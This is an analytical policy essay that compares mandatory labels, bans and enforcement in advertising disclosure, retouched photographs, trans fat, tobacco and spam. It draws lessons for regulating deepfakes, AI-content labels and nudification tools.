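As the *Zauderer* rule illustrates, free-speech law leaves governments more room to regulate advertising than political speech. Advertising is therefore a good place to see what compulsory labels achieve. Regulators have required notices on articles that companies pay for, on influencers' paid posts and on retouched pictures of people. The success of these rules depends both on whether advertisers added the notices and on whether the notices made any difference to readers and viewers.

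### Sponsored articles

Native advertising is paid content made to look like the news articles around it. A bank might pay for a story about the popularity of mobile banking, and often only a label distinguishes it from a reporter's work. Under a 2015 policy, the FTC requires such labels to be clear and prominent.

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read a news story and a sponsored story, which came in 12 versions with different labels. Seventeen people, or 7%, identified the sponsored story as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when it was labeled "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it was labeled with a phrase like "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is very rough because so few people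 recognized the advertising.

The second experiment tracked readers' eyes and found that 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the article, 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. The FTC had recommended the top for printed advertisements. Only 17% of participants recognised the articles as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without realising that the article was an advertisement.

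Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, ran a similar test on 800 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read an article about smartphone banking, which for most of them carried a label marking it as sponsored. The researchers then asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. Only 9% of those who saw a labelled version identified the article as advertising. The share was 3% when the label said "partner content", 10% for "sponsored content" and 12% for "paid advertisement from" followed by the sponsor's name. A large label in a red box raised recognition to only 11%, from 5.5% with small grey text.

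Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean only banners. But even if the true figures were three times as high, most readers would have missed the clearest label.

The few readers who recognise native advertising do seem to be less influenced by it. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, they thought less of the message and the brand, and were less inclined to share the article or act on it. But because so few readers recognise the advertising, the average effect of a label is small. If recognising an advertisement halved its influence on a reader, a label that 12% of readers understood would reduce the advertisement's average influence by only 6%.

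Publishers also have a reason to prefer weak labels. Readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 among those who did not. Part of that gap may be because the readers who recognised it tended to be younger and better educated. But the paper also cites evidence that publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that the content was too easy to recognise as advertising.

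Amazeen reported on a First Amendment site at Middle Tennessee State University that sponsored articles lost their disclosure more than half the time when people shared them on Facebook or Twitter. AI images lose their provenance metadata in much the same way.

These results suggest that the experiments on deepfake warnings overestimated how well labels work, because participants read a specific warning just before the video. A small notice beside a post is more like the label on a sponsored article, though it might work somewhat better because "AI-generated" is easier to understand than "sponsored".

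### How many influencers disclose

Influencers must disclose paid promotion under EU consumer law, and the US and UK have similar rules. In February 2024 the European Commission published the results of a "sweep", a coordinated check of 576 influencers' posts by consumer authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland. *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely*, from the international consumer authority network ICPEN, reports that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it.

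The 80% is the share of influencers who did not disclose systematically, not the share of advertisements without a label, so it would include an influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten. Many others tried to disclose but did so poorly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, 16% used the word "collaboration", which the authorities considered inadequate, and only 34% made the disclosure visible without a further click or scroll.

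ICPEN's own sweep in spring 2026 covered 228 influencers worldwide. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre reports that 92% posted commercial content and one in five disclosed it consistently. Hungary's authority reports instead that one-fifth of the commercial content was consistently disclosed. Neither figure shows a large improvement since the 2024 sweep, although the two sweeps covered different countries and people.

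The 2026 sweep also checked whether influencers disclosed their use of AI. Hungary's National Authority for Trade and Consumer Protection reports in *Consumer protection authorities around the world have investigated the activities of influencers* that the sweep found 35 creators who used AI-generated content, and that 69% of them disclosed it inadequately or not at all. Disclosure was better among the 34 virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with their own accounts. Of these, 65% made it clear that they were not human. The numbers are small, and the AI Act's labelling duty did not yet apply, but the results resemble those for paid promotion.

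UK audits are easier to interpret because they count advertisements. For *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, used software to collect Instagram and TikTok posts from 2024, and experts then reviewed those that might be advertising. In a random sample of accounts, they judged 769 posts to be advertisements and found that 438 (57%) had adequate labels. Across all the accounts the regulator monitored, 82% of the advertisements without adequate labels had no disclosure at all.

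Disclosure is much worse in some industries. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) examined 276 travel advertisements from November 2025 and found adequate labels on 20%. The regulator had chosen travel because the industry had poor results in the earlier audit.

The lowest estimate comes from Twitter. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, studied more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 carried a disclosure such as "#ad". To find undisclosed advertisements among the rest, they trained software to distinguish the language of disclosed advertisements from that of ordinary posts. In a test, it flagged 89.2% of the advertisements and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the ordinary posts.

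The software then flagged 24% of the posts whose status was unknown. Some of those flags were bound to be wrong, so the researchers corrected for the known errors:

share that are advertisements = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

= (0.240 − 0.082) ÷ (0.892 − 0.082) ≈ 0.20

This implies about 19 million hidden advertisements, or 96% of all the advertising in the collection. The figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate, for the same reason that deepfake detectors raise so many false alarms when fakes are rare. If the software wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts, the formula would give 5.6 million hidden advertisements, which is still 88% of the total. A deliberately cautious version of the software gave 82%. However, none of these methods can prove that anyone was paid, because a fan who repeats a shop's discount offer may sound just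 like an advertiser.

| Audit | What it counted | Share with adequate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU sweep, published 2024 | Influencers who disclosed systematically | 20% |
| ICPEN sweep, 2026 | Influencers who disclosed consistently | About 20% |
| ASA, random sample, 2024 | Advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | 57% |
| ASA, travel, 2025 | Travel advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | 20% |
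| Ershov and colleagues, 2014–2021 | Advertisements on Twitter | 4%, or 18% on the cautious estimate |

### Whether enforcement raised compliance

During that period, the FTC published guidance for social media in 2015, wrote to 90 prominent influencers and marketers in 2017, and explained in 2019 that a disclosure should come at the beginning of a post. Over the same period, the average brand's share of undisclosed advertisements fell from 98.4% to 94.4%.

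Only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved their disclosures forward after the 2019 guidance. These nine, including Disney and Best Buy, also began to disclose far more of their advertisements. They tended to be older companies in traditional industries. Younger brands with large followings disclosed least, and Ershov and colleagues expect such brands to rely more on influencers in future.

Germany applied its disclosure rules to influencers in 2016 and began fining offenders the following year, according to the Rotman School of Management. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compares how German and Spanish influencers' posts changed over time. If the two groups' posts would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference in how they changed is the effect of Germany's stricter rules.

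Enforcement led many more German influencers to disclose. But they also posted 12% more sponsored content, and the share of undisclosed advertising that consumers saw went up. The implied authenticity effect may explain the increase. If followers expect labels on advertisements, an unlabelled recommendation looks more sincere and is worth more to a brand. Another possibility is that the business grew because regulation made paid posts seem more respectable. Either way, counting labels would have made enforcement look successful even though consumers' exposure to hidden advertising got worse.

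In 2024, the UK's ASA re-audited 122 Instagram accounts from a 2021 report and found that the share of their advertisements with adequate disclosure had risen from 35% to 49%. The ASA credits its monitoring and enforcement for part of the rise, but it changed its method between the audits and had no comparison group. Zádori (2026) reports in *Ránéztek a hatóságok az influenszerek körmére, több hiányosságot is felfedeztek* that Hungarian influencers also label promotions more often than they used to.

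The consequences of being caught hiding advertising vary widely. After the EU sweep, authorities planned to investigate more than 300 influencers (Law Society of Ireland, *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep*, 2024). Ireland's regulator sent reminder letters without publishing the recipients' names (The Irish Times, 2024). More recent action has been tougher. *36.000 Euro für mangelnde Transparenz* (Pauker, 2026) describes a €36,000 fine for a German influencer. *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* (Hella, 2026) reports that Norway's regulator is stepping up its search for hidden advertising, with possible fines of up to 25 million kroner. It is too early to say whether these measures have raised compliance.

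Platforms' disclosure tools can provide clear labels, but many influencers don't use them. The ASA's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing research report* found that "Paid Partnership", the wording of a platform tool, was among the labels people understood most consistently, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label. In the EU sweep, 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' labels, even though doing so takes only a moment.

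Even a good label leaves many people unsure whether a post is an ad. In an earlier UK test, only 50% to 57% of viewers said that a post was "definitely an ad" when "#ad" or "#Advert" appeared over the image, according to Lewis Silkin's *New ASA report into labelling of influencer marketing*. Many people can recognise an advertisement without a label, so labels mainly help those who can't. When Ershov and colleagues removed the disclosures from sponsored tweets, 34% of survey participants failed to identify the tweets as sponsored.

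Influencers may fear losing their audience if they disclose advertisements. Engagement fell in Germany, and Ershov and Mitchell suggest that followers were probably worse off. But *Influencer self-disclosure practices on Instagram* (2025), which followed 400 influencers in four countries, found that sponsored posts got less engagement than others and that disclosing them properly did not reduce it further. The two findings are compatible if followers lose interest because a post is an advertisement, labelled or not.

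### Retouched photographs

Laws on retouched photographs are the closest precedent for labels on deepfakes, because they too require a notice on a realistic but altered picture of a person. A 2012 Israeli law requires labels on retouched images and bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. France has required fashion magazines to declare retouched images since 2017, according to Dazed's *Norway now requires influencers to declare retouched photos on Instagram*.

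Since 1 July 2022, Norway has required advertisements to carry a standard label if anyone has altered the body shape, size or skin of a person in them. The rule covers influencers' posts if the influencer receives payment or another benefit. The Norwegian Consumer Authority says the rule is meant to make viewers, especially children, aware that the people in advertisements do not really look like that, and to reduce the use of retouched bodies. The second aim depends on advertisers choosing not to retouch so that they can avoid the label, which must fill 7% of the image.

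Influencers could also leave the label off. CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, an early article in a trade publication, found that very little seemed to have changed. It reported that the regulator was investigating complaints but had not fined anyone. Such a law is hard to enforce because retouching is hard to see. In an experiment described in *Altered Images*, more than half the participants did not notice that a photograph had been airbrushed, and many of those who did could not say what had changed. A regulator who suspects retouching may need the original file, which only the advertiser or photographer has.

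The labels have also performed poorly in experiments. In 2013, the psychologist Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed female students fashion advertisements with no label, a general notice that the picture had been altered, or a notice describing the alteration. Students in all three groups became less satisfied with their bodies, and the detailed notice increased dissatisfaction among those who habitually compared their looks with other people's. A 2020 meta-analysis by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers did not find that such labels protected body image.

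Most of this research tested young women who saw a few pictures once, so it provides little evidence about whether a law could help over several years by making retouched pictures rarer. But it is evidence that labels don't achieve Norway's first aim of protecting the person looking at the picture.

Several things may explain why knowing that a picture is altered does not undo its effect. A viewer may compare herself with the picture before she thinks about how it was made. She learns from the label that the model's waist is not really that narrow, but the advertisement still presents a narrow waist as desirable. A detailed label may even draw her attention to the waist. Many viewers also assume already that fashion photographs are retouched, so the label adds nothing for them.

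A sexual deepfake resembles a retouched photograph more than an election deepfake does, because it can do harm even if nobody believes it is real. But a sexual deepfake hurts the person it depicts, while retouched photographs hurt the viewer. The body-image experiments did not test whether a label changes how viewers treat somebody else.

### Action against the deception itself

Regulators can also act directly against misleading advertisements rather than rely on labels. US law makes this easier by requiring advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them, a requirement known as substantiation. If a company advertises that its tea causes weight loss, the FTC can show that the company lacked adequate evidence instead of proving that the tea doesn't work. The agency can then order the company to stop, and a company that violates the order risks civil penalties.

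There is some evidence that this changed what advertisers did. In 1990, the economists Raymond Sauer and Keith Leffler reported evidence consistent with advertising having become more credible after the FTC began its substantiation programme in the early 1970s. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a market of newspapers and broadcasters, where a regulator could keep track of the main advertisers.

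The UK regulator now uses software to do something similar online. According to the law firm RPC's article *ASA & CAP's focus on AI influencer ad disclosures*, the ASA had nearly 34,000 advertisements amended or withdrawn in one year, and its monitoring system had picked up 94% of them. About 84% were unpaid posts on brands' own websites and social media accounts, where it is clear who is responsible. The regulator can therefore get advertisements corrected or taken down in large numbers, but these figures don't measure whether advertisers behaved better afterwards.

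Penalties for hidden influencer advertising have been too rare in the United States to deter many companies. Ershov and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the FTC had never fined an influencer, and that companies such as Warner Bros. and the department store Lord & Taylor had settled without paying a fine. The FTC had fined only one brand, a tea and skincare company called Teami, which paid $1 million, roughly the price of four posts by a celebrity. Spread over the estimated 19 million hidden advertisements on Twitter, that fine comes to about five cents per advertisement, so a company that gained more than that by hiding one had no financial reason to stop.

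Direct action therefore has a mixed record too, but it fails for different reasons. Labels on sponsored articles failed because most readers still did not recognise the articles as advertising. Once a regulator gets a false claim withdrawn, the claim cannot mislead anyone who has not already seen it. Direct action falls short when a regulator finds too few offenders or makes them pay too little.

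### How far deepfake makers resemble advertisers

Advertisers are unusually easy to regulate because they have names and bank accounts, want customers to find them, and expect to stay in business. Even so, in the best audit described above, more than two-fifths of influencers' advertisements had inadequate labels. People who make deepfakes to humiliate or defraud someone are mostly anonymous and may need to succeed only once, so a labelling law that depends on their cooperation is likely to do much worse.

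In one respect, deepfakes are easier to label than advertisements. A platform can't tell from an influencer's post that a brand paid for it, so it depends on the influencer or brand to say so. With an AI image, the platform can instead rely on the mark the generator adds. Regulators would therefore do better to press the few generator companies and platforms than to pursue millions of users, much as they might pursue a brand instead of each influencer it pays.

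Official election campaigns are the closest match to advertisers, because a regulator can find and fine them as easily as it can a tea company. But a regulator can demand proof from the tea company because courts allow governments to police commercial claims. A rule against publishing a recording of a politician without first having evidence that it is genuine would restrict journalists with leaked material as well as people who make deepfakes, and US courts would probably strike it down.

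Suppliers of sexual deepfake tools are more like advertisers than their users are. Nudification services need customers, so regulators could have their advertisements withdrawn, as the ASA does with misleading ones. This would make the services harder for new users to discover, but it would not stop users who already know where to find them.

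## What food and tobacco rules show about labels and bans

Advertising regulators have seldom tried both a label and a ban on the same problem, so their record doesn't show which works better. Governments have tried both on trans fat. Manufacturers make it by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil until it partly solidifies. The fat is a cheap way to improve texture and make food keep longer, but it raises harmful LDL cholesterol. *Quantifying benefits of the Danish transfat ban for coronary heart disease mortality* (Bjoernsbo, Joensen et al., 2022) cites an estimate that deaths from coronary heart disease rise by about 12% for every 1% of daily energy that comes from industrial trans fat.

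### A label, local bans and a federal ban

Since 2006, US law has required packaged foods to list their trans fat content. Restaurant meals carry no such label, so New York City and other local governments restricted trans fat in restaurants. New York had first asked restaurants to stop using it, but compliance was poor, according to *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*.

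In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of trans fat, were no longer "generally recognized as safe", a status that lets companies use an ingredient without approval. Under the order, published in the Federal Register (2015), a company that wants to keep using the oils must first show with reasonable certainty that the use is harmless. Manufacturers had to stop adding the oils to most foods by June 2018, and products already in distribution could remain there until January 2021, according to the FDA's *Trans Fat*.

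In 2003, Denmark became the first country to restrict industrial trans fat in all foods, limiting it to 2% of their fat content, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*.

The table compares the results. The US figures are the FDA's own estimates. Those for Canada, New York and pre-1995 Denmark come from *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* (Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues, 2017), and the later Danish figures come from Bjoernsbo and colleagues.

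| Place and period | Measures in force or on the way | Trans fat before and after |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 to 2012 | Label, local bans | 4.6 to 1.0 g a day |
| Canada, 1998 to early 2006 | Label, voluntary limits | 4.0 to 2.2 g a day (breastfeeding women) |
| New York City, 2007 to 2009 | Restaurant ban | 2.9 to 0.5 g per fast-food purchase |
| Denmark, 1976 to 1995 | Steps before the legal limit | 4.5 to 1.5 g a day |
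| Denmark, 1991 to 2007 | Voluntary changes, then the legal limit | 2.9 to 0.3 g a day (men) |

Americans' estimated intake had therefore fallen by 78% before the federal ban began. The label probably deserves a good part of the credit, because trans fat also declined in packaged foods, which the restaurant bans did not cover. In new prepared meals, it fell by 54% between 2005 and 2010, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. But nobody can say how much of the decline the label caused, because there was no comparable US market without it. Unnevehr and Jagmanaite (2008), in *Getting rid of trans fats in the US diet*, point out that New York's ban and lawsuits against food companies also gave firms reasons to change.

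The label also left gaps that the ban closed. Manufacturers could list less than 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving as zero, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Finalizes Decision to Ban Trans Fat* (2015). Five servings with 0.4 grams each would bring someone to 2 grams, the World Health Organization's daily target, without any label listing trans fat. The label didn't stop manufacturers from going back to trans fat either. The average in new desserts fell from 0.23 grams per serving in 2005 to 0.08 in 2007, then rose to 0.12 in 2010.

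Hyseni and colleagues conclude that bans work best. They report that rules that made producers change their recipes lowered trans fat by about 2.4 grams a day, and labels by about 0.8. These two numbers are poor evidence for that ranking, though it may be right. The 2.4 grams matches the drop in trans fat per fast-food purchase in New York, which is different from a drop in a person's daily intake. None of the 12 empirical papers in the review tested a label by itself, so the 0.8 must come from models. Several of those models estimated the effect of shoppers switching from their usual foods to ones with a "healthier choice" logo, which leaves out any changes producers make in response to a label.

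### Whether the bans prevented heart disease

New York State is a good test because only some of its counties restricted trans fat in restaurants. Hyseni and colleagues' review includes a comparison of hospital admissions in 11 counties with restrictions and 25 similarly urban counties without them. Three or more years after the restrictions began, admissions for heart attack and stroke had fallen 6.2% further in the counties with restrictions than would be expected from earlier trends and the changes in the other counties (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 9.2%). The additional decline was 7.8% for heart attacks alone (2.8% to 12.7%) and 3.6% for strokes alone, though the interval for strokes includes zero. Restrepo and Rieger, in *Trans fat and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2016), used the different dates of the county bans to estimate that the bans cut cardiovascular deaths by 4.5%,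 or 13 per 100,000 people a year.

These effects are surprisingly large. By 2010 the average American was eating 1.3 grams of trans fat a day, or about 0.6% of energy. If each 1% of energy from trans fat raises coronary deaths by 12%, removing all of it would cut those deaths by about 7%, and restaurant meals are only part of what people eat. Intake was probably higher when the first bans began in 2007, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals are still more plausible than the middle.

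*Denmark's Policy on Artificial Trans Fat and Cardiovascular Disease* (Restrepo and Rieger, 2016) compares Denmark with a weighted average of other countries. Before Denmark limited artificial trans fat, the average's cardiovascular death rate had closely tracked Denmark's. In the three years after the limit took effect, Denmark had 14.2 fewer cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people a year than the average.

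*Impact of Austria's 2009 trans fatty acids regulation* (Grabovac, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to Austria and found no effect on deaths. The limit cut average trans fat in the food samples from 3.21 to 0.70 grams per 100 grams of fat, but deaths declined slightly faster in the comparison countries. More Austrian women were taking up smoking, which could have masked a benefit, and producers in the comparison countries may have been removing trans fat too. The median Austrian sample contained only 0.60 grams before the law, so the limit mainly changed products whose fat contained a lot of trans fat.

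Bjoernsbo and colleagues instead multiplied the measured fall in Danish trans fat intake by the known risk. They attribute 1,191 fewer coronary deaths in 2007 (989 to 1,409) to that fall, about 11% of the total decline since 1991. The estimate covers more than the effect of the legal limit, which forced the change in shortenings and frying fats, because margarine makers had already switched to other fats voluntarily. The poorest fifth of Danes accounted for 324 of the avoided deaths and the richest fifth for 143, since poorer people had been eating more trans fat. A label that only careful shoppers read would probably have spread the benefit less well.

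There is very strong evidence that bans remove trans fat from food, but the evidence is mixed on whether they visibly lowered national death rates.

### Labels that change the product

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and reported separately what consumers ate and what producers put in their products.

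| Who changed | Outcome | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Energy | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers | Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers | Other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers | Vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Producers | Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
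| Producers | Trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

Producers' removal of trans fat was by far the largest change, though only three results support this finding. Their sodium cuts were within the range of the changes consumers made, so labels do not always affect producers more than consumers.

The effect on shoppers may be smaller than the table suggests. A Cochrane review by Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, found that people offered a 600-calorie meal chose 11 fewer calories when they saw calorie labels, a reduction of 1.8%. That result combines 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, and the reviewers rate its certainty as high. They also found that people ate 5.9% less, which is close to Shangguan and colleagues' figure for energy. They rate the certainty of that result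 as low because most of the studies behind it took place in laboratories. The review did not assess how food companies responded to labelling.

Since June 2016, Chile has required prominent black octagonal warnings on the front of packages of food high in calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium. The share of products over at least one of the limits fell from 51% before the law to 44% in early 2017, according to *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*. Chile also restricted the marketing of these foods to children and banned them from schools, so the changes can't be attributed to the warnings alone. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* attributes the drop in purchases of sugar, sodium and saturated fat partly to new recipes and partly to shoppers choosing different products.

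Warnings of this type also seem to influence people more than neutral information does. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled 134 studies and found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, and traffic-light colours by 1.5. This fits the experiments in which labelling a false picture "manipulated" reduced belief in it more than labelling it "AI-generated" did.

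A producer can have good reason to change a recipe even if few shoppers read the label. A biscuit brand with $100 million in annual sales and a 20% profit margin would lose $600,000 a year in profit if 3% of its customers read the label and switched to a rival. If a healthier oil would cost $400,000 a year more, the company will use it, and the other 97% of customers will get healthier biscuits without reading the label. Golan, Mancino and Unnevehr, in *Food Policy*, make the same point about consumers who neither know nor care what is in processed food. Competition adds to the pressure. Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler, in *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats Better Align U.S. Diets*, found that manufacturers advertised the absence of trans fat on the front of their packages.

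When the FDA wrote the trans fat label rule, it expected manufacturers to reformulate margarine but did not anticipate a significant fall in the trans fat content of other foods.

### What AI companies and platforms could publish

A biscuit maker can take out the trans fat listed on its label and still sell biscuits. An "AI-generated" label on a post gives the company behind the image generator nothing similar to fix, because everything the generator makes is AI-generated. The equivalent of a trans fat figure would be a number that the company could improve without giving up its business.

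A regulator could send the same test requests to every large image generator, such as to undress a consenting adult in a photograph, and publish the share each one carried out. It could also test whether voice-cloning services will clone a voice without the speaker's permission. For platforms, it could measure the share of synthetic test uploads they label and how long they take to remove a reported intimate image. Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test suggests that outsiders can produce such figures cheaply.

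Few users would look up the scores. But journalists, advertisers, app stores and schools choosing software might, and a company could lose a large contract over a bad score, much as the biscuit brand loses customers who read labels. The scores should come from outside tests, because if platforms reported how many deepfakes they had found, the one that searched hardest would look the worst.

Companies can also improve a score in unhelpful ways. Danish bakers mostly replaced trans fat with saturated fat, which is also unhealthy. A generator tested only on harmful requests could score well by refusing anything that mentions a politician, including satire, so the test would need to include lawful requests too.

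This pressure works only on companies whose customers mainly want something other than what the label discloses. People use nudification services to undress people in photographs, so publishing a 98% success rate would help advertise the service.

### Tobacco warnings and advertising bans

Similarly, cigarette makers could hardly remove the nicotine and keep their customers, so warnings had to work on smokers directly. US packs have carried a text warning since 1966. In a trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016, 2,149 American smokers received either picture warnings on the front of their packs or text warnings on the side for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

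Picture warnings therefore help, but most smokers went on smoking. Lawmakers would also struggle to require similar warnings on deepfakes. A federal appeals court struck down the FDA's picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2012, and cigarette packs have much less free-speech protection than political videos.

Tobacco advertising bans offer a clearer lesson for regulating deepfake tools, which is that partial bans may achieve little. From January 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but not elsewhere. Tobacco companies moved money into magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 their total spending was higher than in 1970, without adjusting for inflation. Broadcasters also no longer had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries in a 2000 paper and found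 that comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking, while limited ones had little or no effect. The economist Jon Nelson disputed even the effect of comprehensive bans in 2003, so the finding about limited bans is more reliable.

A nudification service that cannot advertise on Instagram can switch to other channels, as the cigarette companies did, by buying advertisements on another platform, paying for search results or recruiting users in messaging groups. An advertising ban that covered all these channels would leave it fewer ways to reach users.

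### For and against mandatory disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider set out the general case against disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). For a disclosure to help, lawmakers must identify the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must notice, read and understand it, then use it to make a better decision. A failure at any step defeats the purpose. Each new notice also competes for attention with all the others, so a disclosure that looks sensible by itself may add nothing. Lawmakers keep requiring more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that disclosure takes the place of rules that would work.

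Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure succeeds when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when companies notice and respond to the resulting changes in their customers' behaviour. One of their examples is Los Angeles, where restaurants have displayed hygiene grades of A, B or C since 1998. Diners see the grade at the door, when they can still easily eat elsewhere.

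The evidence for even that example has weakened. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades began, and that admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies mainly to disclosures that depend on readers, so it is not a reason to dismiss the fall in trans fat. It applies fairly well to AI labels on posts. A label on a video appears at the right moment, but someone scrolling through a feed usually only has to decide whether to share it, and labelling a picture as AI-generated hardly affected sharing in the experiments. A published test score for a generator or platform is more promising by Fung, Graham and Weil's standard,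 because a school or an advertiser has a choice to make.

### When everything carries a warning

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows how a warning can lose its meaning. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn faces a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, and private parties who sue can keep a quarter of it. An unnecessary warning costs almost nothing, so many businesses warn without testing, and Californians see the notices in car parks and hotels and on furniture. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers too, so the state exempted coffee the following year.

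If 95% of the dangerous products in a shop carry a warning, and so do 90% of the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio used earlier for detectors is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. A shopper who sees the warning learns almost nothing about whether the product is dangerous. The law has still done some good, because some manufacturers reduced the lead in their products to avoid the warning.

The same could happen to AI labels. The EU can fine a provider for failing to mark synthetic content, but the provider faces no obvious penalty for marking an edit that the law exempts. Anthropic's watermark already covers text that Claude has only proofread. In 2024 Meta renamed its "Made with AI" label "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs with minor edits. As AI features spread through cameras and editing software, a label for any use of AI will eventually appear on most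 pictures. Limiting visible labels to realistic content that could mislead people, as the AI Act's deployer duty does, keeps them informative for longer.

### What does not carry over from food

Food regulators have an easier job than deepfake regulators because they can measure what is in a product. The FDA defined the banned oils by their iodine value, a laboratory measure of how much hydrogen an oil can still take up, with a threshold of 4. No laboratory test can show whether the person in an intimate picture consented, or whether viewers will think a satirical video is real.

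A ban on an ingredient also doesn't restrict speech. To stop companies from using the oils without approval, the FDA only had to find that experts no longer agreed they were safe. It could then leave companies to prove the oils safe. A US legislature could not require people to prove a video harmless before they post it.

Substitutes also matter. Bakers had other oils that worked nearly as well, so a small nudge was enough to make them switch. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake nude has no harmless substitute that would serve the same purpose, so an embarrassing label will not lead them to make something harmless instead.

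One part of the FDA's approach does transfer to deepfakes. Shops and distributors also had to obey the order, but the agency said it would concentrate on the manufacturers who had been adding the oils. In AI, the nearest thing to a removable ingredient is a nudification feature, and regulators can similarly press the companies that supply it. This will reach less of the supply than it did with food, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model no longer need a manufacturer.

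## Spam filters and image matching: where detection did the work

Regulators often could not find the people who sent junk email, unlike the manufacturers who used trans fat. Lawmakers tried compulsory labels and then a federal law against deceptive messages, but email companies' spam filters did far more to keep junk out of inboxes.

### Labels that spammers ignored

Twenty US states passed laws requiring a label in the subject line of commercial email, usually "ADV:" for "advertisement". Some of these laws covered only sexually explicit messages. With a standard label, recipients and email companies could have sorted or deleted advertisements automatically.

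The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) found little sign that spammers obeyed state laws requiring subject-line labels. In the agency's April 2003 study of spam, only 2% of messages carried such a label, though this is not quite a compliance rate because only five states' laws were in force at the time. But the same study found signs of falsity in 66% of its 1,000 messages, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), and spammers who falsify their messages are unlikely to label them honestly.

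The states could do little about spam. Only California won a case, with a $2 million penalty. Missouri tried to sue two senders but could not serve them with the court papers. South Korea introduced a label in 2001, but many spammers wrote it as "A\*D\*V\*", which a filter looking for the exact letters would miss. The legislature banned such alterations and, because spam had not decreased, later required an "@" sign as well.

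The FTC advised Congress against a national label for advertising email. Only honest companies would use it, so a filter that removed labelled mail would delete lawful advertising and let the fraud through. Recipients might also wonder whether an unlabelled message was safe, much as viewers may trust an unlabelled picture. The label would not help anyone find the senders either.

One commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, dissented. He agreed that a label would hardly affect fraud, but argued that many people also did not want honest advertising, which made up a growing share of the email that reached them as filters improved. A similar argument supports marking lawful AI images, because people who want fewer of them in their feeds could filter them out, though the marks would offer little protection against deception.

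### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The CAN-SPAM Act took effect in January 2004 and overrode the state label laws. It allows unsolicited advertising but forbids false sender information and deceptive subject lines, and it requires a postal address, a notice that the message is an advertisement, and a way to opt out. Sexually explicit messages must carry a warning in the subject line and hide any pictures until the recipient scrolls or clicks. The FTC puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per email, the same as for violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty.

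Reputable companies mostly complied with the CAN-SPAM Act. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports that 100 top online merchants all offered an opt-out and 89% honoured it.

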